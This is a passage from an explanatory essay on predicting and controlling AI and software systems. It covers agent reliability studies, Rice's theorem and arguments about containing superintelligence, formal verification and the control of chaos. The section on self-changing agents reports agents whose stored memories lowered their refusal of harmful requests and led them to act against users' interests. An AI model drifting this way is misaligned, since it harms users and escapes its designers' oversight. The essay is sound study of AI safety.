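Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent than small ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were as incoherent or more so, though this trend was noisy. Larger models also made fewer errors overall, so their answers can vary less even when variance makes up a larger share of their error. If a small model has an error of 0.4 and half of it is variance, its variance is 0.2. A large model with an error of 0.1, of which 80 per cent is variance, has a variance of only 0.08, so its answers are easier to forecast.

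The researchers also trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. They learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move toward it consistently, because each step started where the last one had ended and so carried its errors forward.

Averaging E independent answers to the same question divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. If variance and bias start out equal, averaging eight answers cuts variance's share of the error from 50 to 11 per cent. But an agent can't average over several attempts once it has taken an action such as sending an email or deleting a file.

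Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence for this is thin, because they tested tasks with well-defined right answers, where they believe training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They accept that bias, or consistent error, could dominate if training had rewarded the wrong thing.

### Are newer models steadier?

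Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over 24 months. Accuracy improved considerably over that period, but the overall reliability score barely changed. The score combines consistency between runs, robustness to small changes in the task, and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results.

For consistency of outcomes they average this quantity over all tasks:

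(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if a model always succeeds, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that always fails also scores 1. An agent that goes from never managing a task to managing it every other time has become more useful and less consistent. So slow progress on this measure may partly reflect models that have begun to succeed at tasks they could not do before. That is still a real loss of predictability for anyone who has to rely on the result, but it needn't mean that models have become more erratic at what they could already do.

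Agents can also behave consistently overall while varying in the details. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks that required several tools. The agents reliably chose the same tools in the same order, but the details they passed to those tools varied. Agents that were more consistent in their choice and order of tools succeeded more often, while variation in the details made no significant difference. A forecast of which tools these agents would use, and in what order, would therefore do well, and errors in predicting the details would mostly be harmless.

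### Agents that change themselves

In the cases discussed so far, nothing carried over from one task to the next. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that can change through experience by retraining their weights, storing memories, building tools or reorganising the steps of their work. It tested whether the agents unintentionally became less safe. Such a change is a form of the designer's surprise rather than variation between runs, since an agent's behaviour could shift a long way over time while its answers stayed nearly the same from one run to the next at any given point.

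Three of their comparisons have a clear before and after:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent stored strategies from earlier tasks | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Agents in sales, service, medicine and finance received records of past cases | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% |
| A program reorganised a coding agent's workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |

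The first two rows compare the same models with memory on and off, without any change to their weights. In the second row, the researchers wrote the past cases themselves and gave good ratings to an action against the user's interests. The result shows what such memories can do, but not how often agents would acquire them in ordinary use. Telling the agents to treat memories as reference material and make their own decisions lowered the figure from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent.

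The new workflow in the third row, which looked harmless, produced three solutions and selected one. The selection step favoured detailed solutions, and when the request was for malicious code, the most detailed solution was often the most dangerous. Selecting one of several answers can therefore shift behaviour in whatever direction the selection criteria favour, whereas averaging the answers reduces variance.

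Updating the weights changed behaviour more gradually. Every model that trained on data it had generated became less safe, even when the data contained nothing harmful. The researchers checked two of these models every ten steps and saw safety decline fairly steadily. An engineer who ran the same checks could have extrapolated the trend.

A customer service agent with stored memories changed without such warning. Its answers to ten test questions stayed about equally safe for 50 rounds of simulated conversations, then became much worse by round 60. In between, the agent had granted a customer an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with success. Predicting the change would have required knowing that this customer was coming. Tay's designers faced the same difficulty, though the evidence here comes from a single simulated scenario.

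The results for tools are less informative about adaptation. Agents that made a tool for one task and reused it in another acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases. They were not compared with agents that started afresh on the second task, so the rate could simply reflect the models' tendency to write insecure code.

Comparing memory with no memory also leaves it unclear whether the content of the memories matters or just the extra text. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by giving eight models either neutral memories or memories of a preference that did not apply to the task, such as a user's concern about cost. The irrelevant preferences spoiled the tool settings that the agents chose at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. Content clearly matters, but the shift followed the preference,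 so someone who could read the memories would have a good idea of its direction.

### Memory compared with weight updates

An engineer who wants an agent to learn after release can store what it learns outside the model, as text or data, or change the model's weights. An edit to the weights leaves no record of what it overwrote. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) argues for external storage because people can inspect it and in principle undo a change.

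*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) measured a related advantage by comparing two ways of teaching a model a series of new tasks. One method trained a small set of additional weights that affected every input. The other froze the model and wrote new entries to a table, which the model consulted only when particular sequences of tokens appeared. With the additional weights, the model's internal activity on unrelated mathematical text drifted further with almost every task, and the drift rose from 45 to 97 per cent on the study's measure. With the table, the drift stayed small because ordinary text rarely triggered the new entries. This is the most direct comparison of fixed and updated weights, but internal activity can change without a matching change in the answers.

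*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) applied eight methods to the same model, Qwen3-8B, and found that performance could be unstable even when the weights were fixed. One method left the weights alone and kept rewriting the model's instructions. It raised accuracy on financial questions by almost 40 per cent, then lost nearly all of the gain when the model moved on to biology. Instructions are text, but they affect every answer, as the additional weights do. The only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three tasks updated all the weights but trained each new version to stay close to the one before. Stability seems to depend more on what new material can overwrite than on whether that material is stored in weights or in words.

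The form of the memories also affects performance. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), agents that stored records of what they had done succeeded on 53.5 per cent of new tasks, compared with 49.0 per cent for agents that stored general lessons drawn from those records. Like the study of Qwen3-8B, this one compares average performance and does not measure variation between runs.

Few studies rerun complete memory systems, including the stage at which they form their memories. *SubtleMemory* (2026) did so for six systems. Their scores changed by 0.85 percentage points on average, and between 91 and 96 per cent of individual answers were either right both times or wrong both times. Systems with memory can therefore give steady results, at least on a test where they store facts and later answer questions about them. An agent whose actions determine what it experiences next could vary much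 more.

None of these experiments cleanly separates the effects of memory, adaptation and non-linearity. To separate the first two, researchers would have to run one model through the same series of tasks in all four combinations of stored memories on or off and weight updates on or off. They would need to repeat each combination many times from the beginning, because a single run can't show how much the results vary. They would also have to compare combinations with similar average success, because a model that had merely become worse at its tasks could look less predictable. The effect of non-linearity would remain untested, because a language model would not work without its non-linear functions.

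## Does ordinary software pose the same problem?

Ed Porter objected when Loosemore announced his new blog posts on the AGI mailing list in April 2008. Porter was sure that engineers had already built many AI systems with all four characteristics and that these worked roughly as planned, though he couldn't name one offhand. Loosemore replied that he had never denied this. He meant that such systems could not grow into an AGI, because the problem would dominate once a general system had to run on its own for a lifetime. He wrote that existing systems behaved well because people were "mollycoddling" them with short runs and simple surroundings.

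Porter then gave Google's search infrastructure as an example. It stored enormous amounts of information, adapted its indexes, distinguished between individual users and made non-linear decisions, yet it had remained remarkably stable for about a decade. He also complained that Loosemore had not specified in the blog post how large a system had to be, or how much of each characteristic it needed, before design became impossible.

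Google is a good counterexample to the idea that such systems can't work. It is a weaker counterexample to the claim that nobody understands them, because a system can run stably for ten years without anyone being able to derive its behaviour from its rules. Google's engineers also kept monitoring and repairing the system, which is the kind of help Loosemore had in mind. The adaptive controller with one adjustable gain is a clearer counterexample because its equations have an exact solution, but it is a very small system.

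Loosemore's failure to give a threshold shows that he had little evidence, but it doesn't show that he was wrong. Large random networks have a sharp threshold for chaos, and nobody could have stated it before Sompolinsky and his co-authors worked it out. A more serious weakness is that Loosemore could explain away any success as "mollycoddling". To make his claim testable, he needed to say beforehand how long a system must run, and in how varied a setting, before its good behaviour would count against it.

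Much of what Google runs is ordinary software, which Loosemore had treated as predictable. In a 2005 message, Loosemore's imaginary complexity theorist accepts that the core of an AI design might be as predictable as a conventional, complicated program, but expects the complexity to come from the adaptive parts. If conventional programs are also hard to predict, adaptation isn't the only cause of unpredictability.

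### Branches and bits

Nearly every program is non-linear. Suppose a shop's program charges £5 for delivery on orders under £50 and nothing on larger ones. Two orders of £30 cost £10 to deliver, while one order of £60 costs nothing. The point where the program chooses what to do based on a condition is called a branch, and an extra penny can change the choice. Nearly every program also has memory, in its variables and files, so the effects of one branch can persist for as long as the program runs.

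The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1988), in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, thought programs were unlike any earlier machine because changing a single bit can have drastic consequences. A violinist who slightly misplaces a finger, by comparison, plays only slightly out of tune. He added that there would never be a meaningful way to measure changes to a program so that small changes matched small effects.

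When someone challenged that remark, Dijkstra (1992) gave a short proof in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable*. If eight bits store a number and flipping any one bit changes the number by at most 1, then no two stored numbers can be more than 8 apart, because at most eight flips turn any pattern of bits into any other. The eight bits can therefore store only nine whole numbers, such as 0 to 8. Ordinary binary stores 256, but flipping the leading bit of 00000000 changes 0 to 128. With 64 bits, the same restriction allows only 65 numbers, while ordinary binary stores about 18 quintillion.

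The proof works for numbers on a scale, such as prices. But some digital data do have the property that Dijkstra ruled out. In a black-and-white picture with one bit per dot, flipping a bit changes only one dot, and n bits still store 2ⁿ different pictures. A program's instructions generally lack this property, since flipping one bit may turn an instruction to add two numbers into a jump to another part of the program.

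David Parnas, who had worked on software for military aircraft, made a similar argument when he resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned American shield against nuclear missiles. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contrasts software with older kinds of engineering. Most traditional machines can be described by continuous functions, and Parnas wrote that they "can contain no hidden surprises" because small changes in input cause correspondingly small changes in output. Computer hardware is not continuous, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively. Software is neither continuous nor repetitive. A program that makes 30 yes-or-no decisions in a row has up to a billion paths. At a thousand paths a second, a computer could test them all in 12 days, but 60 decisions would take it about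 36 million years.

Parnas is right about software but overestimates how predictable continuity makes a system. The logistic map is continuous, yet an error of a billionth can grow to the size of the map's whole range in 30 steps. A network of rectified linear units is also continuous, so by his criterion it should hold fewer surprises than a payroll program. Continuity guarantees only that a small enough change in the input will have a small effect, and that change may be too small to measure.

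He also observed that software becomes reliable only when people modify it in use. Helicopters carried programmers to Navy ships, and soldiers' trucks in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. With a missile shield, the war would be over before anyone could correct the program. This weakens Loosemore's contrast between narrow systems that people look after and general ones left to themselves, because ordinary software with no adaptive parts needs the same care.

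### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that the halting problem is one of a huge family of undecidable questions about programs. If a property depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and some programs have the property while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, give the example of whether a program ever outputs the letter X.

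The proof turns a checker for any such property into a solution of the halting problem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* sets it out in a few lines, which go roughly as follows for the property "doubles every number it receives":

1. Suppose a checker can always tell whether a program has this property.
2. Take any program M and any input w. We want to know whether M stops on w.
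3. Write a new program that receives a number y, runs M on w, ignores the result, and then outputs 2y.
4. If M stops on w, the new program doubles every number. If M never stops, the new program never outputs anything.
5. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether M stops on w, which no algorithm can determine in every case.

The same construction works for other properties. If a program that never outputs anything has the property, a program that lacks it replaces the doubling step.

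The proof of Rice's theorem doesn't involve learning. M could be a chess program or a tax calculator, and the new program that contains it doesn't adapt. The theorem also covers programs that rewrite themselves, but only because a fixed rule with a larger memory can do the same thing. The theorem therefore can't explain why a learning system would be harder to predict than a word processor. As with the halting problem, particular programs may still be easy to check.

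### Can a superintelligence be contained?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this kind of reasoning to an AI far more capable than any human. They imagined a function Harm(R, D) that always correctly determines whether a program R, given data D, will harm people. For any program T and input I, they then described a program that runs T on I in isolation and harms people if T finishes. Since this program harms people only if T finishes, Harm could be used to solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

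The proof is correct for arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any other program, that its data may be as complex as the state of the world, and that its language includes at least one harmful operation. Apart from its limited memory, a laptop meets the first assumption. But a machine that meets all three may still never do harm. If its program never lets the harmful operation run, a checker that always answers "harmless" is right about that machine on every input.

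The theorem also relies on a stricter definition of containment than safety requires. A control strategy must stop the machine whenever it would do harm and allow it to act otherwise, so it may never raise a false alarm. If false alarms are allowed, the impossibility result no longer holds, because a checker could block every action that it could not prove harmless. Its only errors would be blocking harmless actions. It might block so many that the machine became useless, but the theorem doesn't show how many it would have to block.

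Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that containment resembles other practically important undecidable problems, such as verifying source code. They nevertheless dismiss formal verification, mathematical proof that a program meets stated requirements, because it applies only to restricted programs and inputs. Their best point is that a superintelligence would take in the state of the world. Nobody knows how to define "harms people" exactly for every situation. This serious obstacle would remain even if the halting problem were easy.

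Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the use of Rice's theorem. He formalized machines and their traits, and found that the theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine's intelligence, containment or morality is decidable. Arguments like the original one still appear. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* sets out to prove from Turing's and Gödel's theorems that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. But undecidable questions also arise about programs in every general-purpose programming language, and people still write predictable programs in these languages.

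Melo and colleagues accept the theorem but stress that it concerns arbitrary AIs, whereas designers can start from components with proven properties and combine them in ways that preserve those properties. A neural network without loops always finishes its calculation, so if its input has L bits, someone could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels would require about 10²³⁶ checks. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the outputs instead, using a second program that checks each one and replaces any it finds unacceptable with a harmless reply.

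The difficulty returns when a system runs in a loop. For example, a language model that runs repeatedly as an agent may never stop, and then there may be no final output to judge. One proposed solution is a guaranteed limit on the number of steps.

Their title is too strong, because questions about a program that always halts can still be undecidable if its inputs can be of any length. For example, suppose a program takes a number n, runs another program M for n steps, and outputs "bad" if M has stopped by then and "good" if it hasn't. This program always halts, but it outputs "bad" for some n only if M eventually stops, so no general method can determine whether such a program will ever output "bad". The inputs must therefore also have a maximum length, as they do in a language model with a fixed context window.

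Even then, the question may be decidable only in theory. Melo and colleagues suggest that designers keep the number of possibilities near 2⁸⁰, but checking that many at a billion a second would take 38 million years. They also note that the filter needs a program that can tell good outputs from bad ones, and that writing it is the main practical difficulty.

### Simple programs that surprised their owners

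In April 2011, the cheaper of two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 biology textbook, cost $1,730,045.91 on Amazon, while used copies started at $35.54. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) traced the price to the two sellers' programs, each of which set its price based on the other's. One program multiplied its rival's price by 1.27059, and the other multiplied its rival's price by 0.9983 (January Magazine, *The 23 Million Dollar Book*, 2011).

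Each complete round therefore multiplied both prices by

1.27059 × 0.9983 ≈ 1.268

so they rose by about 27 per cent. On the day of the first price above, the dearer copy cost about $2.2 million. Ten more rounds at this rate give $23.7 million, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. At that point, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), one of the sellers noticed.

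The loop is linear and does not adapt. Anyone who knew both multipliers could have predicted the price to within a few dollars and calculated that it would take 52 rounds to rise from $100 to more than $23 million. The result was a surprise because each seller knew only one multiplier and nobody had examined the two programs together. Neither program looks faulty alone, since a shop can sensibly charge slightly less than a competitor, or somewhat more.

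Large computer services can fail in a way that depends on non-linearity. In 2021 Nathan Bronson and colleagues described "metastable failures", in which a brief disturbance pushes a service into a bad state that continues after the disturbance ends. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 600. If a reply takes more than a second, the user's program abandons the request and resends it, up to twice. The server still processes the abandoned requests.

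Suppose the server now stops for ten seconds. Thousands of requests pile up and every reply arrives too late, so every user's program sends each request three times. The server now receives 1,800 requests a second, and the queue keeps growing even though the original fault is gone. The server can recover only if new requests fall below 333 a second or somebody turns off the repeats.

| New requests per second | What the server does |
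|---|---|
| Below 333 | Always recovers |
| 333 to 1,000 | Works normally or stays overloaded, depending on its past |
| Above 1,000 | Always overloaded |

In the middle range, the service resembles the thermostat with two thresholds. A test at 600 requests a second would show a healthy server with plenty of spare capacity. Bronson and colleagues blame the loop that sustains the failure rather than its trigger. Such loops often come from features that improve a service in normal conditions. For example, repeating requests helps when only an occasional reply is lost.

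Programs called bots make many routine edits to Wikipedia. In the World Economic Forum's *Forget about 'killer robots'*, one of the researchers who studied them reports that some pairs of bots had undone each other's edits for years without anyone noticing. The article concludes that a system becomes exponentially less predictable as it gains members. This example doesn't support that conclusion, because the bots went unnoticed for lack of monitoring, and two bots that keep reversing each other follow a regular pattern.

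The conflict may also have been smaller than it appeared. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker re-examined the evidence in 2017 and found that most of the supposed fights were routine maintenance. For example, when an editor renames an article, a bot redirects old links to the new title. If the editor changes the title back, a bot reverses those changes.

All three cases involve feedback between programs, and none requires the programs to adapt. The pricing loop and the bots were easy to predict once someone had seen the whole system. Predicting the server would require more knowledge, because its future behavior depends on a hidden queue as well as its present load.

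### What makes software tractable

Programmers can't test every path through a large program, so they divide it into modules that affect each other only through agreed inputs and outputs. If a program has ten modules with ten yes-or-no decisions each, a programmer who can check each module separately has 10,240 paths to test. If every decision can affect every other, there are about 10³⁰. Parnas thought modules were helpful but insufficient, because people can't keep track of all the ways many components interact.

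A specification is an exact statement of what a program or module should do. An invariant is a condition that stays true throughout a run, such as "transfers between accounts never change the total amount of money". To prove an invariant, a programmer shows that it holds at the start and that no step can break it. It then holds after any number of steps, whatever path the program takes.

This method also works for programs that adapt. The chatbot rule from an earlier section, θ(t+1) = 0.9·θ(t) + 0.1·u(t), keeps its friendliness setting θ between −1 and 1 as long as θ starts in that range and every message scores between −1 and 1. Each new value is a weighted average of two numbers in that range, so it must also be in the range. This guarantee holds for any number of messages, including ones nobody has seen, but it does not show that the replies will be friendly.

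Tests are weaker evidence because, as Dijkstra pointed out, they can reveal bugs but cannot prove that there are none. They can still support a statistical claim. If a program passes all of 3,000 randomly chosen tests, its failure rate is probably below one in a thousand. The same calculation works for a neural network. In both cases, the estimate applies only to inputs chosen in the same way as the tests, so it offers little assurance against a user looking for weaknesses.

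Bugs appear to be easier to find when the rules a program should obey, called invariants, are known. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs containing 21 known bugs. When the model had to work out the invariants itself, it found 8 of the bugs by writing informal proofs of correctness and 11 by reviewing the code. When the researchers supplied the invariants, it found 21 by writing proofs and 20 by reviewing the code. Part of the improvement probably came from a hint about where to look, because each supplied invariant was one that a bug violated. A programmer checking new code would not know which of its many invariants mattered.

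### From twenty person-years to 123 libraries

With an exact specification, a programmer can try to prove that the code meets it for every permitted input. Until recently, this took an enormous amount of work. The standard example is the operating system core seL4, which controls what other programs can do. Its proof took about 20 person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the proof's length as 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

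Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), which is more than anyone could read. But nobody needs to read them. As Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025), a small program checks each proof and rejects any invalid step, so it doesn't matter if a language model sometimes writes nonsense. People therefore have good reason to trust the proofs, even though nobody can derive the behaviour of the model that wrote them.

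According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the specifications came from existing test programs that fed random data into each library to see whether it crashed. Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could crash the libraries. Testing could not have established this, because there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs.

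The comparison with seL4 somewhat exaggerates the progress. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification requires, while most of the new proofs show only that a library won't crash or misuse memory, a requirement that is nearly the same for every program. An image library could meet it and still turn every photograph upside down. Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal is closer to seL4. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents wrote 5.3 million lines to show that the compiled encryption code matches its specification.

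| Project | What the proof shows | Lines of proof | Who wrote most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The code meets its full specification | 200,000 | People |
| 123 libraries | Mostly that no input up to a set size causes a crash | 180 million | Claude |
| Signal's encryption | The compiled code meets its specification | 5.3 million | AI agents directed by people |

These results undermine the claim by Alfonseca and colleagues that verification suits only highly restricted programs. Programmers usually have a reason to think their program will work, and a proof can often follow that reasoning.

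Every proof still depends on its specification and on assumptions about the world outside the program. Proofcraft (2026), the company that maintains the seL4 proofs, completed a proof that seL4 prevents applications from obtaining each other's confidential data on one family of processors, under a published list of assumptions. If a hardware fault flips a bit, a proof that assumes working hardware no longer applies. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the right specification and model. A proof could have shown that each of the two pricing programs multiplied its rival's price by the intended number, but to rule out a $23 million book, someone would have had to specify what the programs should do together.

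### What a trained network lacks

A trained network is also a program, and the code that runs it is short and easy to specify. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes software that can prove a server ran such code correctly. Its proof shows that a particular language model with 400 billion parameters produced a particular reply, but not that the reply is true or harmless. Engineers have trouble predicting what the weights make the network do, and nobody wrote the weights to meet a specification.

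People can write exact requirements for some networks. They did so for the networks that advise unmanned aircraft, which allowed researchers to prove facts about those networks. For a network that recognises cats, the requirement would be a precise description of every picture that contains a cat. If programmers had such a description, they wouldn't need the network. They train networks mainly for tasks that they can illustrate with examples but cannot define.

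Modules are also harder to keep separate in learning systems. In 2015 D. Sculley and colleagues at Google called this problem entanglement and summed it up as "changing anything changes everything". Suppose a model has to output three times the temperature, and two identical thermometers supply its inputs. If both weights start at zero, training raises each to 1.5. If an engineer then removes one thermometer, the output is half what it should be until retraining doubles the other thermometer's weight to 3, even though that thermometer hasn't changed.

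In an ordinary program, an engineer could replace the faulty part with another that met the same specification and leave the rest alone. The model in this example is linear, so its entanglement comes from training, not non-linearity. Similarly, but on a much larger scale, fine-tuning a language model on insecure code changed its answers to unrelated questions. But entanglement is a matter of degree, and badly organised programs have it too. A network with fixed weights also does not change until somebody retrains it.

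Sculley and colleagues also warned of hidden feedback loops, in which two learning systems affect each other through the outside world. For example, two investment firms' models might affect each other through the share prices they both respond to. The Amazon sellers' programs formed a similar loop, but did not learn. If they had also adjusted their multipliers, knowing both multipliers on one day would not have been enough to forecast the price ten days later.

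Designers can build some invariants into a network. Melo and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose confidence should be a number between 0 and 1. A final function that forces every output into that range guarantees this for any weights, so training cannot break it. But the guarantee covers only the form of the answer, and the network can still label a dog as a cat with 99 per cent confidence.

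In *Loosemore's Proposal*, Michael Wilson (2005) replied to Loosemore that AGIs that could be formally verified would be more like software than like living things. Engineers have since built their most capable AI systems by training them, so these systems lack much of the structure that makes proofs about programs possible.

Another difficulty is that nobody labelled the parts. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording studied this problem in a system that people already understand. They simulated the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran three video games. They recorded the activity of every transistor and analysed it with standard methods from neuroscience.

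Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time from a simulated microprocessor, much as neuroscientists study damaged brains. Some removals stopped only one of the video games they tested, such as *Donkey Kong*, from starting. But a transistor performs a tiny logical operation that many programs could use, so this result shows only that *Donkey Kong* was the one tested game that depended on it, not that the transistor is specific to that game. Other methods picked out real features, such as the chip's clock signal, but none revealed how the chip processes information.

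Neither adaptation nor missing measurements can explain the failure, because the chip doesn't learn and Jonas and Kording had complete data on it. The chip is also far smaller than a modern network. Enthusiasts had worked out its circuit from photographs of a real chip, and the simulation relied on their work, so the experiment doesn't show that such a chip is impossible to understand from the outside. The enthusiasts knew that engineers had assembled it from standard parts such as adders and registers, and they knew what those parts looked like. People who study a trained network have no such list of parts, and the network may not have a comparably short description.

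## Can a system be controlled if it cannot be predicted?

Controlling a system means acting on it to keep chosen quantities within chosen bounds. A cyclist can't predict the next minute of wobbles, but she feels each one as it starts and steers against it before it grows, so she only needs to predict how the bike will move until her next correction.

Physicists used to disagree about whether chaos could be controlled. Around 1950 John von Neumann hoped that scientists would predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. In a reply published in 1988, the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that chaotic motion is "generally neither predictable nor controllable", because a small push only turns one chaotic motion into another (quoted in Dubé and Després, 2000, *The Control of Dynamical Systems*). Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, then showed that well-chosen small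 pushes can control chaotic motion.

### Small pushes on the logistic map

Their method relies on regular motions that exist within chaos but are unstable. The logistic map x → rx(1 − x) with r = 4 has one at 0.75. A run that starts exactly there stays there, but a run that starts close by moves away, and its deviation roughly doubles and changes sign at each step. Suppose a controller can slightly change r. Near 0.75,

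next deviation ≈ −2·(x − 0.75) + 0.1875·(r − 4)

where 0.1875 is 0.75 × 0.25, the effect of r on the next value. The controller wants the next deviation to be zero, so it sets

r − 4 = 10.67·(x − 0.75)

The controller does nothing until x comes within 0.01 of 0.75, so it never changes r by more than about 0.107, or 3 per cent. x is that close on about one step in 68. These steps tend to come in short runs, so the average wait from a random start is longer, about 130 steps. The table shows what happens once x reaches 0.76.

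| Step | Deviation without control | Deviation with control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | −0.0204 | −0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.0391 | −0.000008 |
| 3 | −0.0844 | −0.0000000006 |

Forecasting this map a hundred steps ahead requires knowing the starting value to about 30 decimal places. To hold x near 0.75, even for a million steps, the controller needs only a new measurement at each step, accurate to about 0.003. An error in one measurement moves the next value by about twice as much, but the next measurement shows the deviation and the controller corrects it. Control also makes the map predictable, since x will still be close to 0.75 a thousand steps later.

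Ott and Spano (1995) point out in *Controlling Chaos* that the sensitivity that prevents long forecasts also lets tiny pushes have large effects. Ott and colleagues considered chaos an advantage, because a chaotic system contains infinitely many unstable regular motions and a controller can choose among them. Dubé and Després demonstrated this on the logistic map with its parameter r near 3.8. They made the map hold a steady value, then repeat in cycles of 2, 4, 5 and 7 steps. Each behaviour lasted 2,000 steps, and they never changed r by more than 0.1 per cent. Experimenters soon used the method on a magnetic metal ribbon.

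### What this kind of control requires

The controller has to measure often and act promptly. If it used a measurement one step old and multiplied it by some fixed number, the deviation d would follow

d(t+1) = −2·d(t) + c·d(t−1)

which grows for every value of c. A cleverer controller could use its model to work out the present value from the old measurement, but the measurement error would double in the meantime.

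It also needs a model of how the system behaves near the target, though not a very accurate one. For small deviations, any multiplier between about 5.4 and 15.9 would work in place of 10.67, but x would approach the target more slowly. A multiplier with the wrong sign would drive x away from the target faster than if there were no control.

The controller needs a way to move x in a known direction and must know the target value. If r drifted to 3.9, the steady value would move from 0.75 to about 0.744, and the controller's model would be slightly out of date. Dubé and Després list such drift among the main practical difficulties, along with noise and long waits. In the example, random disturbances of up to about 0.009 per step can't push x out of the controlled range. A rare larger disturbance sends x back into chaos, and the controller has to wait for x to return to that range.

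AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) gives a more general condition for control. The controller must be able to act on the same things as the disturbances that chaos amplifies, and do so before the errors grow large. Completely controlling a human brain would therefore take more than one correction a second, some at precise microscopic locations, which AI Impacts considers impossible.

### Lyapunov functions

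Engineers can sometimes guarantee that a system will stay within bounds without knowing what it will do inside them. A Lyapunov function gives every state a number, like the height of a ball in a valley. The number is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system can take. If such a function exists, the system must approach the target. Region-of-attraction methods use this property to certify stability without solving the system's equations, as *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) explains.

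A similar argument works for chaos, where the system never settles. In 1963 Edward Lorenz studied a simple model of convection, here with its usual settings:

x′ = 10(y − x)

y′ = x(28 − z) − y

z′ = xy − (8/3)z

Let V = x² + y² + (z − 38)², the squared distance from the point (0, 0, 38). In the rate of change of V, all the products of different variables cancel, which leaves

½V′ = −10x² − y² − (8/3)z² + (304/3)z

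Far from the centre, the squares outweigh the last term, so V falls. Calculating where V falls shows that every run ends up within about 39.3 of the point (0, 0, 38) and stays there. Nobody can forecast z far ahead, but it will remain below 78 once the run is in this region.

*A Convex Optimization Approach to Compute Trapping Regions for Lossless Quadratic Systems* (Liao, Heide and colleagues, 2024) turns the search for such regions into a problem that a computer can solve reliably. The method covers models in which the non-linear terms move energy around without adding or removing any, including some models of fluids and the atmosphere. It can handle about 100 state variables.

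There is no standard way to find a Lyapunov function for non-linear systems in general. The system x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y always settles at zero, yet it has no polynomial Lyapunov function, though ln(1 + x²) + y² works. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to be the function instead. The program divides the possible states into regions where the network is linear, checks each region, and adds any violations to the training examples. It found a function for this system, over a limited range of states, in about eight seconds.

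The largest system that Yarbrough and colleagues certified had ten state variables. Their largest neural controller, which had four layers of 64 units, steered a simulated robot arm with two joints, and its proof took 53 minutes. They also proved that checking a candidate function can be extremely hard in the worst case, for much the same reason that proving facts about the aircraft networks is hard. A language model is many orders of magnitude larger and has no obvious resting state that a proof could show it reaches. Any such proof is also only as reliable as its model of the system, as the adaptive controller's late failure showed.

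### Non-linear controllers

The method of Ott and colleagues acts only when the system is near the target, because its simple formula is accurate only there. A non-linear controller can act from anywhere, but some of its pushes have to be large. If it can add a push u to the logistic map, the next value is 4x(1 − x) + u. At x = 0.3 the map alone would give 0.84, so a push of −0.09 brings the next value to the target of 0.75. At x = 0.01 the required push is 0.71.

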